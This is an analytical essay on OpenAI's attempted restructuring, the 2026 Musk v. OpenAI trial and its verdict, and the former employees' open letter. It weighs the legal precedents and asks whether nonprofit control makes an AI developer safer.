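The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026, about six weeks after the date the judge had originally set. OpenAI had already dropped the plan that the twelve opposed, in May 2025, and restructured on other terms that October, so the court could no longer stop the change in advance, as the brief had asked. Musk now argued that OpenAI should turn back into a nonprofit, and he sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

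Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The issue was whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. With the jury out of the room, she also remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

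Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff who appears to be the Rosemary Campbell who signed the brief. If so, at least one of the twelve gave the court her account as testimony, the form the rules prefer, a year after the brief. She said that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her to the company, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. In 2024 she had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, particularly the risk that power would end up with a small number of companies. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that she told the jury on 7 May that she had seen OpenAI drift away from its nonprofit mission of developing AGI safely.

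Her testimony closely matches the brief on both recruitment and concentrated power. It counts for more than the brief because OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to question her. But it is still one person's judgment about a large company, and "drift" is hard to measure.

Two former directors also testified that day about the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and its concerns about his honesty, Swift reported. An expert on nonprofit governance testified too. According to Piedmont Exedra, testimony from the safety employee, the expert, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The directors are important witnesses on this question because they had held the power that the twelve wanted to preserve. But they had also lost a very public fight with Altman and had their own decision to defend.

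Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most damaging testimony about safety procedures. In a recorded deposition that the court played on 6 May, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. More than a year earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a similar allegation, that Altman had falsely said the legal department approved a release without safety testing. Obsolete repeated that allegation in April 2025.

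Markov had inferred from the exit agreements that Altman was probably untruthful about other things. Murati's answer gives some support to that step in his argument, because a senior executive was describing another case under oath, this time about safety. She also said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". Yet Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed board members to justify his removal more fully. She also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has a commercial interest in OpenAI's troubles, but her support for Altman in 2023 makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

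Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with it at all. Her testimony is the most direct evidence from the trial that the control the twelve defended had sometimes failed, because a nonprofit board cannot weigh a release against the mission if nobody tells it about the release. But Zilis is far from neutral. She works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, is the mother of four of his children, and had been a plaintiff in the same lawsuit.

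Musk's lawyers also called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as a paid expert. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity, AP reported. OpenAI had given much the same reason for its stop-and-assist commitment in 2018. Russell's testimony helps explain why the commitment mattered, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had a legal duty to Musk to keep it.

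### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They also attacked his motives. Altman repeated the company's account on the stand, testifying that Musk had wanted control of the for-profit arm, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. He testified that the other founders felt no single person should control AGI. He also said of OpenAI, "Mr. Musk did try to kill it."

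An OpenAI employee told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The testimony made it harder for Musk to present himself as the guardian of OpenAI's mission, though it has no bearing on charity law.

OpenAI's defense did not address the former employees' argument. Even if Musk wanted OpenAI for himself and gave his money without conditions, and so deserved to lose, the nonprofit's directors would still have had the same duty to its mission. OpenAI only had to defeat one donor's claim, and it built its defense to do that.

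### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours after closing arguments on 14 May. On 18 May they found that Musk had missed the deadline for bringing his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. A statute of limitations gives people a fixed time to sue, normally counted from when they knew or should have known about the wrong they allege. Musk sued in 2024, but he knew or should have known about the shift toward a for-profit structure years earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

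The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Gonzalez Rogers. She could have taken months to write her own findings on the facts and the law, but she accepted the verdict the same day and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, The Decoder reported. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached one. The verdict is therefore not proof that OpenAI kept its promises or that it broke them, because a jury can find that a claim came too late without believing it. Musk nonetheless treated the wrongdoing as established, writing on X that the "only question" was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

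The result settled little for the former employees, because the ruling depended on what Musk knew and when, which had nothing to do with them. Gonzalez Rogers had called the charitable trust question a toss-up in March 2025. Fourteen months later, after weeks of testimony, the court still had not ruled on it.

Musk called the decision a technicality and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He warned that the outcome could set a bad precedent for charities and their long-term donors, IBTimes UK reported. Bloomberg Law headlined its report *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*. Appeals courts review what a trial court decided, and the trial court had decided whether Musk sued in time. To get a ruling on the mission, he would probably first have to persuade the Ninth Circuit that he had, and then return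 to Oakland to argue the rest.

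## What did the open letter ask of the attorneys general, and does its argument hold?

Musk's lawsuit depended on what OpenAI had promised him and when he should have known that it had changed course. The signatories of the open letter took their objection to Jennings and Bonta instead, because an attorney general can enforce a charity's duties without having given it money. The letter is dated 17 April 2025. Not for Private Gain published it on 23 April and shared it with the nonprofit's board. Goldman reported that more than 30 experts signed it. Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, are Nobel laureates.

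The letter's argument starts from the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Control of a leading AI company serves that purpose in a way that no sum of money could replace. Directors who gave up control would therefore breach a special duty to that purpose, and the charity would exceed its legal powers.

### What the charity is for

The signatories took OpenAI's charitable purpose from its amended articles of incorporation, filed in April 2020. The articles commit the charity to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and exclude "the private gain of any person". On this reading, building AGI is only a method OpenAI chose to pursue that purpose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said much the same in a 2019 interview that Not for Private Gain quotes: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

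Delaware courts read a charity's articles much like a contract. If the wording is clear, the courts follow it and ignore what the founders said elsewhere. California courts are more willing to consider outside evidence. The signatories have a good case under either approach, because both the text and the evidence from Brockman support them.

OpenAI has not always worded its mission the same way. On 15 May 2025 its lawyers wrote to Bonta to answer a petition from a different coalition, made up of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) gives the mission in one place as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and in another as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The second version makes the company's case much easier, because anything that helps OpenAI raise money or hire researchers almost automatically serves a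 mission to develop AGI. Under the first version, OpenAI also has to show that its own success makes a good outcome more likely. The lawyers may just have been careless, since OpenAI had by then agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

One passage in the Charter does help OpenAI's case, because it says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective and that advocacy alone would not be enough. The signatories, who also quoted the passage, were right that staying at the frontier is a means to the mission, but the Charter treats it as a necessary means. A nonprofit that kept control but let the company fall far behind would also be failing its mission.

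### Six safeguards

To show what would be lost under the December 2024 proposal, Not for Private Gain compared it with the existing structure. The comparison covered the promises Altman had described to the Senate, plus OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
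|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to advance the purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no |
| The board commits to an independent majority | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Yes | No by default |
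| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Unknown |

The first two entries are the most important, and they follow from the law on public benefit corporations. The others are less certain. On the profit caps, the signatories relied on press reports that recent investors had made removing the caps a condition of investing. On AGI, they pointed out that Microsoft's contract gave it no right to the technology, and cited a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed dropping that restriction. Reports conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares in the new company, and he denied a rumor that he would get 7%.

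OpenAI had not said publicly what would happen to any of these last four safeguards, but it may not have decided to drop them. The signatories could fairly criticize the company for not explaining its plans in almost four months. However, a PBC can write extra protections into its founding documents, and OpenAI might have added some later.

But OpenAI's leaders had once thought that the PBC form was not enough. When a Hacker News user asked in March 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, Brockman answered that it had needed to write its own rules. He listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. The December plan gave up full nonprofit control and included no commitment to the other two. Altman had also defended the caps, telling the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that OpenAI had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit".

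### Could any price replace control?

OpenAI responded to concerns about the nonprofit's loss of control by saying that the nonprofit would be rich. The signatories replied by imagining a nonprofit that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other charitable work. An unnamed former employee also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but without the point about what the money would be for. The signatories had good reason to choose it, because Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in a May 2015 email, with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit.

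But the comparison exaggerates OpenAI's position. The United States had one Manhattan Project, while several companies are trying to build AGI, and a nonprofit that controls one of them can't decide what the others do. The signatories relied on this fact when they argued that America did not depend on OpenAI to stay ahead of China. That argument partly conflicts with the comparison, because if OpenAI is one leading laboratory among several, control of it is worth less to the mission than control of the Manhattan Project would have been.

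Control of OpenAI would still be worth a great deal, since the nonprofit would decide how one leading company tests and releases its models. The signatories argued that a foundation could in principle use its money to gain influence over AGI, but could no longer buy as much influence as this nonprofit already had. That seems right, because no other leading laboratory was offering to let a charity control it.

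They also noticed that the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up control. In its April 2025 court filing, OpenAI said the nonprofit would exchange its "current economic interest" for shares in the PBC. Suppose the nonprofit's claim on future profits was worth $40 billion and it received $40 billion in shares. It would be no richer than before and would have given up control for free. Most of the wealth that OpenAI presented as the plan's benefit already belonged to the nonprofit.

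OpenAI has a partial answer. The nonprofit was last in line for profits and might have received nothing for many years, whereas it could sell shares or borrow against them. OpenAI's 15 May letter mentioned "more immediate access to capital", which is a real advantage for a charity that wants to make grants soon. The signatories replied that the nonprofit could already make grants, and cited tax filings that show grants of $10.3 million in fiscal 2020 and $2.6 million in fiscal 2023. Those sums are tiny next to a $300 billion valuation, and if anything they support OpenAI's complaint that the nonprofit did little except hold control. But nobody explained why the nonprofit had to lose control to hold shares it could sell.

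OpenAI had said the nonprofit would spend the money on health care, education and science. The signatories also cited two California cases, *Holt* and *Queen of Angels*, for the rule that a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, however good another use may be. Under that rule, for example, a hospital charity can't decide to run a museum. OpenAI could reply that putting AI to work in clinics and schools spreads the benefits of AGI, which is part of its mission. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the prevention of harm, which depends on choices inside the company.

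Miles Brundage, who previously led OpenAI's policy research, had raised a related worry the day after OpenAI published its plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that he feared a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much leeway to turn into a "normal company". He argued that product decisions, such as pricing and safety measures, had to serve the original mission too.

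### OpenAI's case from money and staff

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was the cost of competing. In its April court filing, OpenAI said that training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3, released three years earlier. The lawyers told Bonta in May that two rivals were also investing heavily. Google had committed $75 billion, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025.

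Investors were also unhappy with the structure, and those in recent rounds had attached conditions that would apply if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure". OpenAI added in the 15 May letter that many potential investors had declined because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". It named none of them, and it had a reason to stress its difficulties because it wanted a regulator's consent. Still, the investors' conditions make the general claim believable.

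Not for Private Gain answered that OpenAI had conflated capital structure, which determines who gets the profits, with control, which determines who makes the decisions. A company can change its capital structure without changing who controls it. Founders of technology companies often sell ordinary shares to the public while keeping special shares that let them outvote everyone else, and in principle a nonprofit could do the same. OpenAI's need for money might therefore justify lifting the profit caps, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit should stop running the company.

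This is the letter's best reply, though it isn't quite complete. Investors accept a powerful founder partly because the founder also wants to get rich. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity might one day order the company to stop selling its best product, so some investors would pay less for shares or refuse to buy them. OpenAI could have argued this openly and shown how much money was at stake, but it mostly complained that its equity was unfamiliar.

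OpenAI did give one reason that concerned control. In December, it complained that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. The signatories replied that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission. For example, it had to look after investors well enough to keep raising money. It was barred only from favoring them at the mission's expense. If OpenAI wanted to remove that limit, its own explanation supports the signatories' objection.

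OpenAI's argument about recruitment has the same weakness. Its competitors could offer researchers conventional shares, while OpenAI offered them a less familiar interest in capped profits. The signatories replied that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage by design, and that attracting talent served the mission only indirectly. This somewhat understates the importance of recruitment, because a nonprofit gains little by controlling a laboratory that its best researchers have left. But OpenAI could give staff better equity without taking control from the nonprofit. The twelve former employees had also told the court that nonprofit control was one reason people joined.

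### Rivals in America and China

The argument about competition depends on the assumption that the world is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals do. The company nearly said this in the April filing, where it said that blocking the restructuring would help competitors that "do not share OpenAI's mission".

The signatories did not accept this, and listed complaints about OpenAI's conduct, from rushed safety tests to private lobbying against regulation. They also argued, independently of those complaints, that OpenAI differed from its rivals because it was a charity with a duty to put humanity first, and that the plan would remove this difference. A company can't easily claim that it deserves to win because of its structure while asking permission to drop that structure so that it can win.

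OpenAI's own statements partly support this. It told Goldman that its PBC would be similar to those of Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". By that account, OpenAI would differ in where some of its profits went, but the people running it would have much the same duties as those running its competitors. Yet three weeks later its lawyers warned Bonta that AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission, and gave xAI as their first example. The lawyers evidently didn't think xAI's PBC status offered much protection.

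China was an argument that the signatories expected rather than one that OpenAI had made for this plan. In a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI had warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America in AI by 2030. It might say next that restructuring would help an American company get to AGI first. Not for Private Gain had two replies:

- OpenAI is not the only American company at the frontier. If an American victory is what matters, the nonprofit could lend its computers, staff and technology to another company or to the government, as the Charter foresees in a related case.
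- A company that puts profit first might damage American interests. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was lobbying for looser export controls so that it could sell more of them in China.

The first reply is logically sound but awkward in practice. Most of the American companies that OpenAI could help were conventional businesses or PBCs, with the same incentives that the signatories distrusted in a restructured OpenAI. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to help only a "value-aligned" project, and it could say that none existed. The signatories saw this difficulty, since they wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it thought any competitor met the standard. The second reply is only an analogy. It shows that profit and national security can conflict, which few people would deny, but it offers little evidence of what OpenAI would do.

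### *Oberly v. Kirby*

The letter bases its legal conclusion mainly on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court case that Encode had cited to the federal court. The case arose from a family quarrel over a foundation that Fred M. Kirby had set up in 1931 with money from his chain of five-and-dime stores. In 1986 his grandson, also called Fred, removed his three siblings from the board and replaced them with his wife and children. The siblings sued, and Charles Oberly, Delaware's attorney general, joined on behalf of the public and challenged an earlier deal that all four siblings had approved.

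In that deal the foundation had swapped about 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, a company that the younger Fred chaired, for about 2.1 million shares in American Express. All four directors owned large amounts of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal reason to favor Alleghany. The judges nevertheless found the swap fair and ruled against the attorney general. Tax law was forcing the foundation to sell, and any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount, while Alleghany paid the market price.

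The judges said that a court can't second-guess the wisdom of valid decisions by a charity's directors, any more than it can in a business. In the next passage, they said that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The signatories quoted the passage about the special duty but not the one about deference, which OpenAI's lawyers would certainly have quoted.

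Together, the passages let directors choose among reasonable ways of serving the purpose but forbid them to endanger it. The dispute over OpenAI was about whether the December plan was a reasonable way of serving the purpose or would endanger it.

Much would then depend on who had the burden of proof. If directors have a personal interest in a deal, they must prove that the price and the negotiations were fair. If directors without such an interest approve it, the attorney general can still challenge the deal as a clear threat to the charity's purpose or assets, but the Supreme Court of Delaware said the attorney general would have to prove the case. The court expected judges to examine such an approval more closely than they would a business's, but did not decide how much more closely. Altman was one of OpenAI's ten directors in April 2025. Unless several of the others had something to gain,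 the burden of proof would probably have fallen on Jennings.

### May directors sell control at a fair price?

A fair price was enough to protect the Kirby directors, but their foundation existed for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes in general. The judges described its business as holding investments and giving away the profits, and said that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect its purpose. The Alleghany shares were a source of income, and American Express shares could replace them. OpenAI's nonprofit has a much narrower purpose, and control of the company was its main way of pursuing it, so by the same reasoning a fair price might not be enough. The judges never considered facts like these, but this is a natural extension of their ruling.

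According to Goldman, the coalition that OpenAI answered on 15 May mainly wanted the nonprofit to receive fair market value for what it gave up. The former employees and their co-signatories thought this missed the main issue. OpenAI's lawyers took a narrower view than either group of what the nonprofit had to protect. They told Bonta that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally" its stakes in the capped-profit company, and did not list control. If the lawyers were right, directors who got full value for the stakes would have protected the assets, but they would still have had to advance the charity's goals, which the Delaware judges had made a separate duty.

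Other cases show how much freedom charity directors usually have. In business law this freedom is called the business judgment rule, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes it as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, in the early 1960s, Delaware's courts judged a charity's grant of 55% of its assets to another charity by the rules for corporations, which are more flexible than those for trusts. In 2014 a Delaware court upheld a relief charity's removal of a director and rejected his claim that the other directors had breached their duties, according to *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a note on the case by the law firm Potter Anderson.

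None of these charities gave up the thing it existed to control. The signatories' closest precedent came from Pennsylvania, where the attorney general sued in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. According to Not for Private Gain, the court found that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss. The signatories' argument about OpenAI is very similar. But a Pennsylvania ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, and this one concerned a trust. The Supreme Court of Delaware had refused to hold charitable corporations to the stricter rules for trusts, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation chooses flexibility.

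Several law professors signed the letter, including Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard, Samuel Brunson of Loyola University Chicago and Michael Dorff of UCLA. Their signatures show that serious lawyers found the argument credible. But the signatories had taken a side, and one of them, Lessig, was also representing the twelve former employees in court. A commentary in Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, took a similar view from outside the group, describing OpenAI as having in effect made a deal with California and Delaware to put its mission ahead of profit. That fairly describes what a charity owes the public, but it doesn't settle whether directors may change how they pursue the mission when they honestly believe the old way will fail.

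The signatories therefore had a good case, but they overstated its certainty when they wrote that the law on price "is clear". A charity must clearly use its assets for its purpose, but it was much less clear that a Delaware court would overrule independent directors who had studied the alternatives and concluded that a well-funded PBC would do more for humanity than an underfunded company controlled by the nonprofit. The case for stopping the plan would have been strong if the record showed that the board had accepted investors' terms without looking for a way to keep control.

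### What the signatories wanted done

Only an investigation could show which kind of board this had been. Not for Private Gain gave the attorneys general thirteen questions to put to OpenAI, in three groups:

- **The board's reasons (four questions).** Why was removing nonprofit control the best way to serve the purpose, and what alternatives did the board consider? What had changed since Altman praised the safeguards in May 2023? Did the profit motive no longer create the bad incentives he had often described? How much had investors influenced the decision?
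- **Personal interests (two questions).** Which directors were taking part, and with what conflicts? Would any of them receive shares or other benefits?
- **The plan itself (seven questions).** Who would govern the PBC? What would hold it to the mission? Who could act if it harmed humanity? Would it keep the Charter's promises? Did OpenAI think that humanity was in danger if another company built AGI first? What would happen to the profit caps and the money above them? Who would own AGI?

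The questions about alternatives and personal interests matter most legally, because the answers could decide how much deference the board deserved and who had the burden of proof. The question about profit caps could have been the most expensive for OpenAI. It came with a request for every internal analysis of what the profits above the caps might be worth.

The signatories also asked Jennings and Bonta to stop the restructuring and preserve the safeguards. Some of their requests went beyond what OpenAI already had, such as letting directors and people with a special interest in the matter, as well as the attorneys general, enforce the duty to the mission. OpenAI conceded the central demand, continued control by the nonprofit, less than two weeks after the letter was published.

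The signatories' last demands concerned the board. They wrote that the existing safeguards had apparently not been enough to stop management from trying to remove those safeguards. They wanted a majority of directors to have no financial interest in the company, and enough expertise on the board to recognize when the company was acting against the mission. They also asked for prompt answers from management and a staff and budget sufficient to oversee a business with thousands of employees. They wanted the attorneys general, or an independent body the attorneys general appointed, to supervise the changes.

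The signatories also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure. The Supreme Court of Delaware has said in a footnote that the state's courts have the power and the duty to remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity. But it set a high bar for removal in the same case. The younger Fred Kirby had broken a charitable foundation's rules for eleven years by failing to appoint enough members, and had then concealed the appointment of his own family for two more years. The judges let him stay because nobody had shown that the foundation lost money or that he had made any.

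## Does control by a charity make an AI company safer?

The signatories' legal argument depends on the belief that a company building AGI will behave more safely if a charity controls it. If that belief is wrong, the nonprofit had little to lose by giving up control. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the open letter, explained the reasoning to Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a Lawfare podcast. In his example, OpenAI must choose between testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and releasing it quickly to raise more money. Investors want it released next week, but a board with a legal duty to the public can make them wait two months for the tests to finish.

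### From a legal duty to a delayed release

Hedley's example contains an argument in four steps, each of which needs certain conditions to work:

1. Investors and rivals push the company to release early. This is dangerous only where their interests differ from the public's.
2. Directors who owe their duty to the mission refuse. They have to hear about the release in time, understand the risk and be able to make the refusal stick.
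3. If the directors give in, an attorney general can hold them to their duty. The attorney general has to find out what happened and show that the directors endangered the mission, which is harder than showing that they made a debatable choice.
4. Directors who must balance the mission against profit refuse less freely. For this to be true, something has to constrain them, such as lawsuits or the fear of losing their seats.

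Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, doubted on the same podcast that investors and the public want such different things. He said attention to safety will often be the right business decision. Hedley agreed that their interests overlap a lot, but said the charity's duty matters where they don't. Hedley seems right. A chatbot that insults customers costs its maker money, so any company will fix it. But if a model slightly raises the chance of an epidemic, most of the expected harm falls on people who have never dealt with the company, and its investors can lose no more than they put in.

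Having to balance profit limits directors less than the claim suggests. Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already put safety first if they can plausibly say that it will pay off for shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that judges show the same deference to a PBC's directors, and that only fairly large shareholders can sue over how those directors balance profit and public benefit. A PBC's board could therefore almost certainly order Hedley's two-month delay without losing in court. The open letter's signatories also conceded in a footnote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly.

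The legal difference matters more when directors don't want to delay the release. A PBC's board may let it go ahead, and Hedley said that nobody had ever held a PBC to account for neglecting its public benefit. An attorney general, however, can sue a charity's board for neglecting its mission. Shareholders also normally elect a company's board and can replace directors who cost them too much money, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors. That freedom from investors probably matters more from day to day than the threat of a lawsuit.

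The duty's effect depends on enforcement, however, and an attorney general who learns about a rushed release from a newspaper is too late to prevent it. Few other people can enforce the duty. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, took the verdict against Musk as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a charity's duties.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

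The nonprofit's directors used their power most forcefully in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and said they had lost confidence in his candor. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that they had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", as quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Altman was back within five days. Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats when he returned, CBS News reported.

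The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder had overruled them. But they could not keep him out, because they would have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff. According to California Insider, lawyers at the 2026 trial raised a podcast in which Altman said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn’t quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own.

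Employees had a financial reason to revolt. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year, and Altman's dismissal put that gain at risk. But some had other reasons. According to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted, Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified for Musk, said she had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that everyone would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. If that is accurate, at least one employee opposed the nonprofit's directors because she wanted to protect the same mission they did.

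The dismissal is also an imperfect test of Hedley's argument. The directors acted because they doubted Altman's candor, not to hold back a model. Removing a popular chief executive with little explanation is far more provocative than delaying one product by two months, and staff might well have accepted a delay. Murray and Andhov are right that the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable lost, but this was the hardest kind of case, and the board handled it badly.

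### Can directors do too much?

Most critics of mission-minded directors expect them to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that such directors can also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose directors or trustees can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker.

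When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, they resolved their disagreements with Unilever in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever let the licensee sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

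Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies, so OpenAI may have become less safe. The comparison is a useful warning, but it rests on only two cases, and a boycott has little in common with a decision about a dangerous product. Fried had also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

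The claim about researchers is doubtful too. When Jan Leike of the Superalignment team resigned six months later, he blamed the company's preference for products, not the board's attempt to remove Altman. The damage to the board is clearer. Directors willing to confront Altman lost their seats, and OpenAI replaced them mostly with senior figures from government and the technology industry.

### OpenAI's safety record under nonprofit control

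Not for Private Gain acknowledged safety problems at OpenAI that arose while the nonprofit had full legal control. The letter cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date in 2024, and that its testing had become less thorough by April 2025, with too little time and too few resources for finding and reducing risks. It also cited a report that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

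Campbell testified at the trial that OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her own team left the company rather than take other jobs there. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired, told the jury that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice reported. His opinion assumed that the allegation was true, and the jury never had to decide whether it was.

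McCauley, who served on the board, testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's directors had meaningful oversight of the business, just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. She also worried that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the unusual structure to work, according to the news report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

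The signatories anticipated the objection that, in light of this record, the safeguard was worthless and OpenAI would lose nothing by removing it. They wrote in a footnote that if OpenAI breaks a commitment to its charitable purpose, "the answer is to enforce it", not to remove it.

That is a good answer to many of the lapses. Directors can't object to a skipped test that nobody tells them about, and the stronger board the signatories demanded would have been better informed. Weiss doubts that this would be enough, arguing that safety failures can come from ignorance as well as greed, and that outside directors usually know less about a product than its founders do. But the worst allegations about OpenAI were that managers knew about safety reviews and skipped them. Giving managers more knowledge would not solve that problem, but well-informed independent directors might.

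The signatories' remedies do much less about the weakness the directors discovered in 2023. Even a well-informed board would have had to back down if nearly all the staff were about to leave. An attorney general might help, since directors who can say the law leaves them no choice are harder to bully, but employees would have to believe the attorney general was ready to act.

It is also hard to know how OpenAI would have behaved without nonprofit control. Managers may have been more careful because they knew the board could dismiss them, although there is little evidence of this. The record suggests that nonprofit control protected the public only weakly. It was still worth keeping, because strengthening an existing board is much easier than persuading investors to hand control back to a charity later.

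### Employees and suppliers with a share of the profits

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, two economists who signed the open letter, had earlier described how companies lose their social commitments, a process they called amoral drift. A bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to drop some costly commitment. Each small shareholder knows that one vote hardly matters, doesn't feel responsible for the result, and sells. Boards expect this and drop the commitment themselves to avoid a takeover. One protection they suggested was an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation, which helps explain why OpenAI's structure appealed to them.

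*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders when the greater threat came from its staff and Microsoft. Both had a share in future profits, so they wanted much the same things as shareholders, but they could also cripple the company by leaving. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders" and concludes that nonprofit control probably made the problem worse, because the board was too distant from the staff to anticipate how they would react.

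It also concludes that a PBC, the form proposed in the December 2024 plan, probably wouldn't have prevented the drift. Researchers would still have been scarce, and OpenAI would still have needed other companies' computers. Giving employees ordinary shares with no cap on their value could have made these pressures stronger.

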